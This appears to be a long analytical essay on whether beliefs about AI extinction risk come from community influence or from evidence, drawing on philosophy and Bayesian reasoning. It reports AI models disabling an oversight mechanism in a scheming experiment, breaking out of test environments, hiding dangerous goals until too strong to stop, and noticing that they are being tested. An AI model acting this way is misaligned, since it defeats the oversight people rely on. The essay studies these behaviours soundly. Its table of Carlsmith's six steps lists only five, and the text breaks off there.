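Some of the AI companies' harshest critics also say that beliefs about superintelligence came before the business. The philosopher Émile Torres told Hendrix (2024), in *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power*, that the profit motive explains what most companies do but is at most half of the explanation for the leading AI companies. In Torres' account, Demis Hassabis and Shane Legg had long been involved in the movement around superintelligence when they co-founded DeepMind, and they did so because they expected superintelligence to bring either utopia or, by default, destruction. Google bought DeepMind in 2014 because it saw a chance to make money. Torres says much the same of OpenAI and Anthropic.

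Torres and the AI ethicist Timnit Gebru coined the name TESCREAL for the movement. It stands for transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. The first four concern remaking human beings, spreading through space and creating superhuman intelligence. Longtermism holds that the effects of our actions on the far future are among the most important considerations in ethics. Gebru's research institute, DAIR, asks on its page *The TESCREAL Bundle* how artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do roughly whatever a human mind can, became a dominant goal.

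In their 2024 paper in *First Monday*, Gebru and Torres trace the ideas to the twentieth-century Anglo-American eugenics tradition. They argue that its discriminatory attitudes persist in the movement to build AGI, and that talk of "safety" and "benefiting humanity" helps the movement avoid accountability. They want researchers to build systems for defined tasks, which engineers can test for safety, instead of one system meant to do everything.

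In *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, Brennan accepts part of this. Yudkowsky thinks AI research should stop, and the investor Marc Andreessen thinks people will die if it is delayed, yet both assume that human minds aren't unique and that AI will do much to determine the future. Brennan compares them to Republicans and Democrats, who would look alike to a medieval peasant because both believe in elections. But Brennan argues that Torres writes as if anyone who holds one of the seven beliefs holds them all, when many effective altruists worry about AI and have no interest in transhumanism. Brennan thinks the real disagreement is factual. Whatever their philosophy, people will put AI ahead of climate change if they expect it to threaten extinction within thirty years, and not otherwise.

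Brennan's example is a bigger problem for the TESCREAL argument than Brennan suggests. If Yudkowsky and Andreessen share the bundle, it can't explain why one expects extinction and the other abundance. It might explain why both think superintelligence is possible and important, and therefore why the companies exist. Torres claims roughly this much, saying that without these ideologies people would almost certainly not be talking about AGI now. That claim is about how the race began, and it has almost no bearing on the risk of extinction if superintelligence is built. Whether a connection with eugenics would discredit the belief is a separate question.

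### Forums, fellowships and money

A few founders can't account for the beliefs of thousands of staff. *Field-building and the Epistemic Culture of AI Safety* (2024), by Shazeda Ahmed and four co-authors, examines how the wider community recruits and what it counts as knowledge. The researchers began in 2022 with the FTX Future Fund, through which the cryptocurrency billionaire Sam Bankman-Fried paid for work on AI risk until his exchange went bankrupt that year. They then analysed four kinds of activity: web forums and career advice, AI forecasting, safety research, and prize competitions.

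They conclude that several overlapping communities have merged into one "epistemic community" with shared values and methods of producing knowledge, and that its recruiting and research reinforce each other. In their account, a typical recruit is a computer science student who joins a campus group, reads *Superintelligence*, follows the forums, takes a job building language models, and reads safety papers on the same forums in the evening.

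In Overthink's *AI Safety with Shazeda Ahmed*, Ahmed said that recruits came mostly from computing, mathematics, physics and philosophy, and shared a small canon of books. Much of the research appeared on forums without peer review, where others quickly built on it. Some people came for the money; Ahmed told Hendrix that the Future Fund had paid for computer science professors to take a semester off teaching, and that the professors saw this as just another grant. In the same interview, Jacob Metcalf, who co-edited the journal issue, said allied nonprofits spent $10 million a year on congressional fellowships.

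When the paper's introduction appeared on LessWrong, one reader complained that it described a lot of activity without a clear main finding. That is a bit unfair, but it does point to a limit of the method, which is the lack of a comparison. Ahmed and colleagues deliberately left parallel communities, such as the one that calls its work "AI ethics", out of their study. Particle physicists also share a canon, train one another's students and depend on a few funders. Brennan makes a similar point about Torres, that every social movement raises money and tries to win over influential people. The study can therefore show that AI safety has a strong culture, but not that this culture distorts its conclusions more than other fields' cultures distort theirs.

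Ahmed also told Overthink that when ChatGPT came out, many people on the fringes of the community who had been sceptical suddenly became very concerned. This fits the evidence thesis, because the forums and the money had been there for years, while ChatGPT was new. Ahmed herself regards its public release as a marketing stunt.

### The comparison with religion

A community with a canon, recruiters and a belief about the end of the world is easily compared to a religious movement. *The AI Apocalypse* (Thelot, 2026) compares it to millenarian religion, which expects a catastrophe and then a perfect age. The religious story has six stages: the world is corrupt, a prophet gives warning, a time of suffering follows, humanity's survival becomes uncertain, a higher power intervenes, and utopia arrives. In the AI version, the corruption is the weakness of human bodies and minds, the suffering is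 lost jobs and social upheaval, and the higher power is the researcher who solves alignment. Thelot concludes that the warnings should concern policymakers less and are more interesting as "an expression of repressed ancient anxieties".

The comparison does explain some of how the community lives. *Sex, AI, and the Apocalypse* (Duncan, 2026), a hostile essay, describes a ceremony in a Berkeley music hall in December 2025. Nearly five hundred people attended, including employees of organisations trying to build or contain AI. A choir of twenty-eight sang, and the chandeliers dimmed one by one. At the darkest point the organizer, Raymond Arnold, said "I don't think we’re gonna make it." People who sing together about a danger would probably find it harder to announce that they no longer believe in it. But Arnold doesn't seem to have built the ceremony around that danger. He invented it in 2011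 as a broad humanist holiday for nineteen friends in a New York apartment. By 2025 he put the chance of an AI catastrophe above 50% and worried that the ceremony was inadequate for the subject.

One of Thelot's own examples shows why the comparison is not a reason to dismiss the warnings. Thelot illustrates the fifth stage in a secular story with scientists who divert an asteroid at the last second. Asteroids are real, and someone who warned of one would fit the pattern however good the telescope data were. The pattern fits true and false warnings equally well (a likelihood ratio of one), so fitting it is no evidence that a warning is false.

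Palladium's *The Lifecycle of an Apocalypse* gives another reason to think the religious parallel is loose. Millenarians expected Christ to transform society into a permanent utopia, not technology to destroy it. The essay compares the fear of AI more closely to secular fears that began after the First World War, when writers and politicians across the West came to believe that new weapons would end civilization. Later generations feared radioactive fallout, overpopulation, exhausted resources and nuclear winter. Civilization survived, and the essay suggests that people want such predictions more than the facts justify. Still, it notes that each prediction has its own reasoning, which needs to be judged separately.

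That record deserves some weight as a base rate, but it could never include a correct prediction of human extinction, because nobody would be left to write it down. Survivors would have noticed mass famine or ruined cities, so failed predictions of those do count against the people who made them.

Critics who make the religious comparison sometimes use a disputed idea, that failed prophecy only strengthens belief, to argue that people worried about AI will never learn from missed deadlines. The idea goes back to *When Prophecy Fails* (1956), by the psychologist Leon Festinger and two colleagues, who had joined a small group around Dorothy Martin. She predicted a great flood in December 1954 and rescue by flying saucers. When neither came, according to the book, the believers held on and began looking for converts. Thomas Kelly examined newly unsealed archives for *Debunking "When Prophecy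 Fails"* (2025) and found nearly the reverse. The group had sought converts well before the date, and its members soon gave up the belief afterwards. The researchers had also interfered, for example by fabricating psychic messages.

Kelly's findings remove the most famous evidence for the claim. They don't establish the opposite, since one small group that included many undercover psychologists is poor evidence about believers in general. The way to find out whether people who worry about AI change their minds after a missed forecast is to check their own records.

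### Expectation and what the models do

Old beliefs could also survive by influencing how people interpret new evidence. Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues (2025), of the UK government's AI Security Institute, raise this concern in *Lessons from a Chimp*. They examine research on "scheming", in which an AI covertly and strategically pursues goals its developers didn't intend, and compare it with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes human language.

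The best-known ape, a chimpanzee called Washoe, learned 132 signs and signed "water bird" on first seeing a swan. Her trainers raised her like a child and wrote down whatever impressed them. The psychologist Herb Terrace began just as hopeful about his own chimpanzee, Nim, but he recorded every session and counted the signs. The recordings showed that trainers were unconsciously prompting Nim. His longest "sentence" was a string of sixteen signs demanding an orange, with no grammar. After Terrace published his findings, funding for this research collapsed.

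Summerfield and colleagues see the same weaknesses in research on scheming: striking anecdotes, missing control conditions, and words like "understand" that assume what the experiment should test. In one study they discuss, researchers told each model to achieve its goal at all costs, then let it discover that its developers wanted something else. Some models disabled an oversight mechanism. They may have been scheming, or they may have been following an unusually forceful instruction. The researchers might have unintentionally prompted the behavior they expected to see, as Nim's trainers did.

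One answer is that some of these experiments try to show only that a behavior is possible. *A World in which AI Evaluates AI*, a 2026 sociology conference paper, lists "existence proofs" among the ways safety researchers make speculative risks tangible, along with stress tests and small-scale models of a larger danger. A single case is enough to prove that a behavior can happen, but it gives hardly any idea how often the behavior will happen when nobody is trying to produce it. An extinction-risk estimate needs some idea of that frequency. The paper on chimpanzees also came out a year before the break-ins Marks cited, which no experimenter had set out to produce.

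Summerfield and colleagues think existing methods are too weak to support strong claims either way, and say they want better ones because they take the existential risk seriously. An analogy with apes can't prove that expectations have distorted the study of AI. A direct test would be to give the same transcripts, stripped of any mention of scheming, to researchers with high and low extinction-risk estimates and ask each group what the model was doing. If the groups disagreed, critics would have evidence that prior belief matters, though the transcripts alone wouldn't show which group was biased.

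### Telling transmission from selection

Some of the best numbers on how people enter the field come from Open Philanthropy, the funder that Karnofsky went on to lead, now called Coefficient Giving. Asya wrote *The case for AI safety capacity-building work* as a member of its team for bringing people into work on catastrophic risks. The team gave away more than $150 million in 2025. In 2023 it surveyed 329 people who worked on such risks or seemed likely to, including employees of AI labs, and asked them to name the four biggest influences on their careers.

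| Influence named, without prompting | Respondents (of 329) |
|---|---|
| A university group | 82 |
| 80,000 Hours, a career adviser | 66 |
| Effective altruism conferences | 38 |
| Yudkowsky's writing | 37 |
| Bostrom's writing | 12 |

Sixty percent named at least one programme or organisation that the team was funding, which at first sight is strong evidence for transmission. Because organised groups hand out the old texts, the figure is weaker evidence than it first appears that the groups mattered more than the texts did. Marius, who founded the AI testing organisation Apollo, was given *Superintelligence* in his first week at university in 2015.

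The survey also covered careers, and a person can change jobs without changing their mind. Asya's life stories include people who were persuaded of the risk and people who already believed in it. Aric came out of a 2022 workshop persuaded that AI safety mattered a great deal. Max had decided in high school that human-level AI would arrive in his lifetime and needed careful handling, but he didn't know anyone was working on it. Adam believed from an early age that superintelligence would be frightening but assumed he wouldn't live to see it. He joined a reading group at Harvard, made most of his close friends there, and became more convinced of the urgency as language models improved. He seems to have believed superintelligence would be dangerous before either influence, though both could have led him to expect it sooner. Asya picked these people because she thinks they do important work,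 so her sample can't be used to estimate how common each path is.

Counting a group's worried members also wouldn't show whether the group persuaded them or they were worried before they joined. At a hypothetical university, 100 of the 1,000 computing students already worry about extinction. A reading group there recruits 40 of the worried students and 10 others, and changes nobody's mind. A group at a similar university recruits 5 worried students and 45 others, and persuades 35 of the others. Both groups end up with 50 members, 40 of them worried.

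To tell the groups apart, someone would have to ask members for their estimates before the first meeting and again later, including members who had left by then, because a group can also become more worried when its doubters leave. A survey of current members would miss people like Torres, who spent ten years in the movement before becoming one of its main critics.

Fellowships offer a cleaner comparison, because they turn many applicants away. Organisers could record every applicant's estimate at the start and, a year later, compare those who narrowly got in with those who narrowly missed out. If both groups' estimates had moved by the same amount, the fellowship probably hadn't persuaded anyone, and high estimates among fellows would reflect who applied. If the fellows' estimates had risen further, the fellowship would have passed on the belief. The comparison would understate the effect,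 since rejected applicants often enter the field another way. Two research organisations rejected Ryan, another of Asya's examples, and he then joined the pilot of MATS, a fellowship in AI safety research that he now helps run.

Even if an older idea clearly reached a researcher through other people, that wouldn't show why the researcher accepted it. The reason could be a good argument or a wish to keep their friends. In *Deceptive Alignment and Homuncularity*, a forum dialogue, one writer describes suddenly realising that they had no good reason to expect larger language models to develop a hidden, consistent goal. The writer urges readers to trace where their own belief in this danger came from, and to ask whether what they had observed was really much more likely if the danger was real than if it wasn't.

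## When the origin of a belief counts against it

Some replies to Coxon's resignation focused mainly on who gains from fear of AI. Tenbarge (2026), in *I don’t believe AI will kill us all*, wrote of a "billionaire campaign to profit from your panic". The subtitle of Ball's essay describes extinction by AI as a story "imposed by the AI industry itself". Arguments like these risk the genetic fallacy, which is rejecting or accepting a belief because of its origin.

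Klement (2002), in *When Is Genetic Reasoning Not Fallacious?*, gives the example of a politician who adopts a position on gun control because a study shows that voters won't elect her otherwise. Her motive has no bearing on whether the policy is good. If the position had cost her donations, that wouldn't prove her right either. Similarly, Coxon's lost equity is evidence that he means what he says, but not that AI will kill anyone.

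Origins do sometimes matter, though. "You just believe that because..." is a criticism only when the cause of a belief isn't also a reason for it. White (2010), in *You just believe that because*, gives the example of his belief that a man called Tom has a baby boy. He believes this because he remembers that the baby's name is Owen, and that memory is also a good reason for the belief. In the same way, if someone fears AI because she watched a model break out of a test environment, what she saw is both the cause of her fear and a reason for it.

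A bad cause can leave a belief unsupported without showing that it is false. Klement compares careless thinking to a magic eight-ball, a toy that answers yes-or-no questions at random and is right about half the time, so a belief that came from it may still be true. To show that a belief is false from its origin alone, a critic would need to trace it to a source that is usually wrong, such as a teenager determined to believe the opposite of whatever his parents believe. Critics of the AI safety community would have to show that its members are reliably wrong, which is much harder than showing that they are biased.

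### Irrelevant influences

In 1961 the philosopher G. A. Cohen chose Oxford over Harvard for graduate school, more or less on a whim. He later noticed that philosophers of his generation who studied at Oxford tended to accept the distinction between analytic truths, which hold because of what words mean, and synthetic truths, which depend on how the world is. Those who studied at Harvard tended to reject it, although both groups knew the same arguments. In *Irrelevant Influences*, Vavova (2016) uses Cohen's story to ask when discovering such an influence on a belief should lower a person's confidence in it. She defines an irrelevant influence as one that has affected a belief but has no bearing on whether it is true. Everyone's beliefs have such influences, so not every irrelevant influence can disqualify a belief.

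Vavova describes an imaginary experiment in which a volunteer watches a short video, reads some data on pet therapy for elderly patients, and becomes convinced that it works. The experimenters then email her that half the volunteers saw hidden images designed to make the data look convincing. They can't tell her which half she was in. She can't argue that she must have been in the other half because pet therapy does work, since that assumes the belief in question is true. She should become less confident. An experimenter, like anybody, might also have been primed at some point, but she has no particular reason to think so and needn't change her mind.

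Vavova concludes that people should revise a belief to the extent that they have good independent reason to think they are mistaken. An independent reason is one that doesn't rely on the belief itself or the arguments for it. White had been suspicious of the stronger demand that people find independent proof that their thinking is reliable, because nobody could meet it. Under Vavova's rule, people can keep a belief until they have a specific reason to doubt it.

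To apply the rule here, suppose a student joins her university's AI safety group because it meets on Tuesdays, when she is free, and the AI ethics group meets on Thursdays. She put the risk of extinction at 2% before she joined and now puts it at 30%, but she knows she would have ended up near zero in the other group. If, setting aside everything she has learned about extinction, she thinks both groups are equally good at finding things out, she is in Cohen's position. Suppose there is an even chance that her estimate rose only because of the people around her, and not because of the arguments. A rough correction would be the average of 2% and 30%, which is 16%. But if the safety group's members had a much better record of forecasting in other subjects, she would have an independent reason to trust them and could keep more of the increase.

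Schoenfield (2014), in *Permission to Believe*, is more lenient. She argues that the same evidence sometimes allows more than one rational response. Palaeontologists disagree about what killed the dinosaurs, for example, and it would be strange to call most of them irrational. A woman raised in a religious community may learn that she would have been an atheist if she had grown up elsewhere. Schoenfield thinks that if both views are rational, this discovery gives the woman no reason to suspect that she has reasoned badly. Schoenfield is less sure about Cohen, because a belief picked up in adulthood is more likely to conflict with the standards a person already had.

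On this view Adam, who was frightened of superintelligence from an early age, has less reason to doubt himself than Aric, who was persuaded at a workshop in 2022. The prior-conviction thesis implies nearly the opposite, that the oldest beliefs are the most suspect. But Schoenfield asks whether a person may keep a belief, and her answer gives nobody else a reason to share it. If rational people could estimate the risk at 1% or 30% depending on their upbringing, a government can't learn the actual risk by checking that its advisers are rational.

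### The debunking argument, premise by premise

Kahane (2011), in *Evolutionary Debunking Arguments*, sets out the general form of an argument that discredits a belief by explaining it. Applied to extinction-risk estimates, and with his condition about other support written in as a separate premise, it runs:

1. People give high extinction-risk estimates because a community and its books taught them to expect catastrophe.
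2. This process does not track the truth, and would have produced the same estimates whether or not the danger was real.
3. These people have no independent support for their estimates.
4. Therefore, their estimates are unjustified.

The first premise makes a demanding claim about causes, because a bad influence discredits a belief only if it explains the belief so fully that good reasons played no part. Kahane points out that Einstein might never have taken up physics if he had been a better musician, but that this is no objection to relativity. The copy of *Superintelligence* that Marius received in his first week at university may explain why he started thinking about AI without explaining what he thinks now. For people who were worried before they met the community, the premise is false as it stands, and a critic would have to trace their worry to something else, such as science fiction.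 Kahane calls some well-known historical explanations of moral beliefs "at best sketchy speculations", and Newport's history is open to the same criticism.

The best support for the second premise comes from how people enter the field. Kahane cites the philosopher Mulgan on the "experience machine", an imagined device that could give people any experience they wanted. Most philosophers think this thought experiment refutes the view that only pleasure matters. Many undergraduates aren't convinced, but few of them become philosophers, so the agreement among philosophers is less impressive than it looks. Agreement among AI safety researchers should also count for less, because people who find the arguments for AI risk silly seldom take jobs in AI safety.

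That discount applies to the headcount, and an individual in the field may still be judging the arguments on their merits. Garfinkel, for example, lowered his estimate when he found gaps in the classic argument. One case can't establish that the community's thinking is reliable, but it shows that a conclusion can lose some support there when the arguments for it are bad.

The third premise, that the belief has no independent support, is the weakest. Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, set out the case for extinction risk as a series of steps, which a reader can check without knowing who first proposed them. They also describe a route to catastrophe that doesn't need superintelligence. In 2022 Urbina and colleagues showed that an AI system built to design medicines could easily generate thousands of potential chemical weapons instead.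 Someone who had never heard of Bostrom could understand why that matters. This finding falls far short of establishing a risk of extinction, but even limited independent support contradicts the premise.

A critic might reply that people who are already worried will always find reasons to stay worried. Kahane answers with the speculation that Karl Marx's ideas about alienation came from a painful skin disease said to cause self-loathing. If the disease prompted Marx to look for good reasons and he found some, those reasons could justify his belief. If the disease also determined which reasons seemed good to him, he was only rationalising. The same distinction separates a healthy change of argument from the "justification drift" that worried Garfinkel. In either case the reasons themselves might be good, and we couldn't find out whether they were by studying Marx's life.

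Kahane thinks debunking has the most force where people have no further reasons to give and rely on intuition. With extinction risk, this usually happens when someone has to estimate the probability. A researcher may be able to defend every step of the argument and still have no calculation that gives 10% rather than 1% or 40%. Their friends and what they have read could easily influence the estimate without their noticing. Debunking therefore does little to weaken the claim that superintelligence could be dangerous, but it casts serious doubt on any particular percentage, including a very low one.

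### Credit for an early warning

Nobody can have adjusted an early warning to fit evidence that didn't exist yet, but philosophers have argued for nearly two centuries about how much credibility this adds. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prediction versus Accommodation* (2018), William Whewell held that a theory can't correctly predict a surprising result by chance. John Stuart Mill thought such successes impress only the ignorant. John Maynard Keynes later argued that people who propose a hypothesis in advance usually have other reasons for it, and that the credit belongs to those reasons rather than to the timing.

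A thought experiment by Patrick Maher shows why the date can matter anyway. One person watches 99 coin flips, writes down the results, and adds a guess about the hundredth. Another predicts all hundred before the first flip and gets the first 99 right. Even if the two lists are identical, most people would trust only the second person's prediction for the hundredth flip. The chance of getting 99 flips right by luck is (½)⁹⁹, or about one in 630 billion billion billion, so the second person almost certainly has a method that works. Similarly, a good enough record of early warnings would be evidence that whatever produced them tracks the truth, which would count against the second premise of the debunking argument.

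A warning earns this credit only if it was specific enough to be proved wrong. Barnes, in *The Paradox of Predictivism*, imagines a psychic who makes many precise predictions about a stranger's life, all of which come true. The stranger would have some reason to believe in her powers, but not if she had only foreseen "changes at work". "Machines will one day escape our control" is about as vague as that. A better warning would have named the kind of system and what it would do, for example that AI trained for ordinary tasks would start getting around its restrictions without being told to, once it was capable enough to see how.

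The warning must also have differed from what the best rival view implied at the time. If sceptics would have expected the summer's break-ins too, as Newport's account implies, the break-ins are not evidence for either side. A fair comparison would use what sceptics wrote beforehand, since sceptics, too, can adjust their explanations afterwards.

Failed warnings also matter when judging a successful one. If twenty people each publish an independent warning that has a 10% chance of coming true by luck, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or about 88%. Readers who hear only about the successful warning will overestimate its author's foresight.

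Even if a precise warning about AI misbehavior comes true, it might not support a claim about extinction. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes "arbitrary conjunctions", such as the statement that the sun is made of helium and 17 is a prime number, in which confirming one half gives no support to the other. "AI systems will evade their restrictions, and superintelligence will kill everyone" would be an arbitrary conjunction unless the same reasoning leads to both halves. In the classic argument it partly does, because a tendency to acquire resources and avoid shutdown is meant to explain both the minor misbehavior and the final catastrophe. The claim that an AI would become strong enough to kill everyone, and would want enough power to do it, still needs separate support.

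### The same argument against sceptics

A critic could apply the same numbered argument to a sceptic's estimate, and commercial interest is the easiest cause to find. Swoboda and colleagues cite Nick Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs, who said that current problems with AI deserve our full attention and doubted many of the more futuristic predictions. Meta develops AI and would bear some of the cost of strict rules on advanced systems, so Clegg's reassurance is as open to suspicion as LeCun's.

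Professional training is a more complicated influence. The security experts in Hall's *AI insiders fear extinction. Security experts see a familiar fight* argue that the incidents on record call for tighter oversight, not panic. Their training is highly relevant to the break-ins, since they know how break-ins usually happen and what stops them. But it could mislead them about superintelligence, because they have never defended a network against an attacker far more intelligent than any human.

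Distaste for the community can also strongly influence what people believe about AI risk. Someone might read about the choir and the dimming chandeliers in Berkeley and decide that the subject is ridiculous. The singing is an irrelevant influence in Vavova's sense, though a reader might easily mistake the reaction for common sense.

Sceptics have independent reasons too, including the gaps that Garfinkel and Kraus found. But some popular objections are about the effects of discussing the risk, rather than the risk itself. A 2023 editorial in *Nature* argued that talk of AI doom fuels a competitive race, encourages investment and draws attention away from present harms. Swoboda and colleagues found no evidence that the talk had caused the investment. Funding for generative AI did rise nearly eightfold from 2022, to $25.2 billion, but they think a simpler explanation is that ChatGPT attracted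 the money and the added investment then made people more worried. Even if the talk does distract from present harms, that would be a reason to discuss something else and wouldn't make extinction less likely.

Debunking the beliefs of both sides doesn't show that the sceptics are right. Kahane stresses that debunking can show that a person isn't justified in believing something, but not that the belief is false, so a debunked estimate of 10% doesn't become 0%. If the student had been free on Thursdays instead, the ethics group might have moved her from 2% to 0.1%, and the same rough correction would bring her back up to about 1%. Her corrected estimates in the two cases, 16% and 1%, would still differ, but by a factor of about 15 instead of 300.

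A sceptic could object that any claim about the end of the world should start from a very low probability. That may be true, but the objection relies on the record of failed predictions of doom. Anyone can examine that record, so it supports the objection independently, even if the sceptic dislikes effective altruists.

In *The Genetic Fallacy*, Yudkowsky (2008) advises people who lose trust in a source to doubt everything they got from it, but not to simply believe the reverse. He says they should be especially suspicious if they still believe the source's early suggestions. This applies to anyone who came to fear AI through the classic argument, gave up the argument and kept the fear. It applies equally to a sceptic who first dismissed the risk because chatbots made silly mistakes and now dismisses it just as firmly for a different reason.

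### When origins stop mattering

Yudkowsky also argues that a belief's history becomes irrelevant once there is enough evidence for the belief. The chemist August Kekulé first saw the ring structure of benzene in a dream, but chemists have since gathered extensive experimental evidence for it. Similarly, in Marc Lange's variation on the coin example, the first 99 flips strictly alternate between heads and tails. It hardly matters who predicted them in advance, because anyone can see the pattern and say what should come next.

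For extinction risk, the equivalent would be present evidence that persuades someone who never held the earlier belief. She would need to see the arguments and the evidence on both sides without joining the community. If she also estimated the risk at about 10%, it would no longer matter how Hubinger first became worried. If her estimate were 1%, the difference might come from his history, or from things he has seen inside Anthropic that she hasn't. Latecomers such as Hinton are the closest real examples, although they too had opinions about technology before considering this question.

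Chemists could keep testing Kekulé's proposed structure for benzene until it no longer mattered that he said the idea came from a dream. Predictions of human extinction can't be tested that way, because nobody would survive to report the result. A newcomer can look at evidence on whether AI systems pick up goals that nobody intended, or hide what they are doing. But to estimate from that evidence the probability that everyone dies, she would have to rely partly on her own judgment, and it would be fair to ask where that judgment came from.

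## What revising a belief on evidence looks like

A person's history can't settle whether their estimate rests on evidence, but watching how they respond to new evidence may help. Probability theory has exact rules for revising an estimate, and people can look stubborn while following them or open-minded while breaking them.

### Two people and one result

Bayes' rule, named after the eighteenth-century English minister Thomas Bayes, is easiest to use with odds. Odds compare the probability that a claim is true with the probability that it is false, so 75% is the same as odds of 3:1. The rule is:

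new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

Suppose Ana gives a 1% probability to the claim that a superintelligence, if anyone builds one, would kill everybody, and Ben gives it 50%. They both read about an experiment whose result was three times as likely if the claim is true as if it is false. Ana's odds go from 1:99 to 3:99, so her probability rises to 3/102, or about 2.9%. Ben's odds go from 1:1 to 3:1, so his probability rises to 75%.

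Ana and Ben have both updated correctly, but they still disagree, and they are further apart in percentage points than before. Ben moved by 25 points and Ana by about two, so Ana might seem to have ignored the evidence. Lasting disagreement therefore doesn't prove that anyone is dogmatic.

Enough evidence would bring Ana's and Ben's estimates closer together. After five results of the same strength, each would multiply their odds by 3⁵, or 243, which puts Ana at about 71% and Ben at 99.6%. The results would have to be independent, so five newspaper stories about the same break-in would count as one result.

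This assumes that Ana and Ben agree about the likelihood ratio, but people arguing about AI often don't. Newport thinks the ratio for the summer's break-ins is close to one, and Marks thinks it is higher. If Ana sided with Newport, she could read about a hundred break-ins, stay at 1%, and still be following Bayes' rule. To tell whether she was being dogmatic, someone would have to ask why she chose that ratio, and whether she chose it before or after learning what had happened.

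People also misjudge how strong evidence is. *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals* (Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler, 2021) found that people react too much to weak evidence and too little to strong evidence, both in a controlled experiment and in data from betting and financial markets. The study did not concern extinction, but much AI news is weak evidence. A reader who adjusts their estimate a little after every viral demonstration may be responding to evidence and still changing it far too much overall.

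### Which part of the estimate moved

For a given date, the timeline and the conditional risk combine roughly by multiplication:

risk = probability of superintelligence by that date × conditional risk

*How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022) estimates the chance that superintelligence arrives separately from the chance that it kills everyone if it does. Suppose that in 2019 a researcher thought superintelligence had a 20% chance of arriving by 2050 and a 50% chance of killing everyone if it did. Her estimate of the extinction risk was 0.2 × 0.5, or 10%. Since then she has watched AI systems improve much faster than she expected, and she now puts the chance of superintelligence by 2050 at 60%. She still puts the chance that it would kill everyone at 50%, so her estimate of the risk is now 0.6 × 0.5, or 30%.

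The total has tripled because of evidence about what AI can do. She still multiplies by the same 50% for how dangerous it would be, and prior conviction could still explain that figure.

For this reason a single number, or even a series of them, is hard to interpret unless the person also gives the two factors. Even if progress in capability made her certain that superintelligence would arrive by 2050, her total couldn't go above 50% unless she also changed her mind about the danger.

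The two factors aren't completely separate. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* adopts the philosopher Toby Ord's estimate of a 10% risk from AI this century, which already assumes that people will work hard to reduce the risk. Without that work, according to the paper, the risk would probably be far higher. If superintelligence is coming in five years instead of thirty, people have less time to do the work, so the researcher might reasonably raise her conditional risk from 50% to 60%. Her total would then be 36%, but she still wouldn't have learned anything about how AI systems behave.

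### Evidence that can count both ways

If alarming behavior by an AI would raise someone's estimate, then a lack of alarming behavior has to lower it. Yudkowsky, in *Conservation of Expected Evidence*, derives this from a simple identity, in which H is a claim, E is a possible observation, and P(H|E) is the probability of the claim given the observation:

P(H) = P(H|E) × P(E) + P(H|not E) × P(not E)

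A person's estimate today has to equal the average of the estimates they might hold after seeing new evidence, weighted by how likely each outcome is. If that average were higher, they would already have a reason to raise today's estimate.

Suppose a developer thinks there is a 20% chance that a new model has picked up a dangerous goal. Her test flags 60% of dangerous models and wrongly flags 20% of safe ones, so the chance that it flags this model is 0.2 × 0.6 + 0.8 × 0.2, or 28%. If it does, her estimate should rise to 0.12/0.28, about 43%. If it doesn't, her estimate should fall to 0.08/0.72, about 11%. The average of these two estimates, weighted by the chance of each result, is 20%, her starting estimate.

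Yudkowsky's example of people breaking the rule comes from Friedrich Spee, a priest who heard the confessions of people condemned as witches and wrote about their trials in 1631. The court took a wicked life as proof of guilt, but it also took a good life as proof, since witches supposedly try to seem virtuous. It treated both fear and calm in prison as proof too. The reasoning might have sounded plausible at any one trial, where people heard only the half of the argument that applied to the accused, but Spee saw many trials and noticed the trick. Yudkowsky says this is why scientists write down their predictions before an experiment.

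The equivalent mistake about AI is to call a model dangerous if it misbehaves in a test, and to say it is hiding the danger if it behaves well. If either result would raise someone's estimate of the danger, that estimate was too low before the test. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith overheard somebody who worried about AI say, offhand, that experiments could make them more concerned but only abstract arguments could make them less so. The same rule applies to sceptics. If Newport can treat the clean record of OpenAI's ordinary coding agents as a reason to worry less, a bad record would have been a reason to worry more.

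Worried people can still reasonably treat good behavior as weak evidence, because the classic argument includes a machine that behaves well until it is too strong to stop, and such a machine would pass most tests. Suppose a model with a dangerous goal behaves well in 95% of tests and a safe model does so in 99%. If a developer starts with a 20% estimate that her model has a dangerous goal, a good result should lower it to about 19.3%, while a bad result should raise it to about 56%. The good result changes her estimate only slightly, but she still has to lower it, and she can't count the result as a sign of danger.

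Her figures also imply that she should expect a good result about 98% of the time. If tests kept catching models in clumsy misbehavior, at least one of those figures would be wrong, and she might have to give up the idea that dangerous models hide well.

Good behavior can properly raise an estimate of risk only when something suspicious comes with it. For example, a model might behave perfectly but write in its reasoning that it is probably being tested. If the developer counts that combination as alarming, she has to find good behavior without such a remark more reassuring than she otherwise would.

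The same arithmetic applies to the years without a catastrophe. In *Against The Generalized Anti-Caution Argument*, Scott Alexander imagines a doctor who warns a patient that 100 mg of an experimental drug may not be safe. The patient takes it and is fine. The same thing happens at 250 mg and 500 mg, so the patient stops listening to the warnings, takes 1,000 mg and dies. Alexander thinks people make the patient's mistake when they mock safety researchers for having worried about earlier, smaller AI models.

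When an AI model doesn't cause a catastrophe, someone who said it probably would should lose a lot of credibility, but someone who said there was a small chance should lose very little. In one of Alexander's examples, a person is evenly split between two theories, one giving a 2% chance of disaster at each of three steps and the other giving no chance. After three safe steps, the person's confidence in the first theory falls only from 50% to 48.5%. If that theory had instead given a 50% chance of disaster at each step, confidence in it would have fallen to about 11%.

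The drug analogy assumes part of what is in dispute. Every drug is toxic at some dose, so the doctor knows that a dangerous dose exists. Alexander argues that it would be surprising if AI never became able to hack important systems or help terrorists, which is hard to deny. But that doesn't settle whether AI would kill everyone at some level of ability, and a sceptic who doubts it can treat each safe year as slightly stronger evidence of safety than Alexander does.

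### Carlsmith's estimate

Carlsmith joined Open Philanthropy in 2019 to work out what the organisation should believe about AI. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021) breaks the case into six steps and gives each a probability, assuming the earlier ones hold. His estimate is unusually easy to examine because he published these probabilities as well as the total, and later criticised the estimate himself.

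| Step, by 2070 | Probability |
|---|---|
| People can build, at a reasonable cost, AI that plans, understands power and beats the best humans at important tasks | 65% |
| They have strong incentives to do so | 80% |
| Building such AI so that it won't seek power in unintended ways is much harder than building a version that will, but that still looks attractive to use | 40% |
| Some of these systems seek power and do more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% |
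| This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% |
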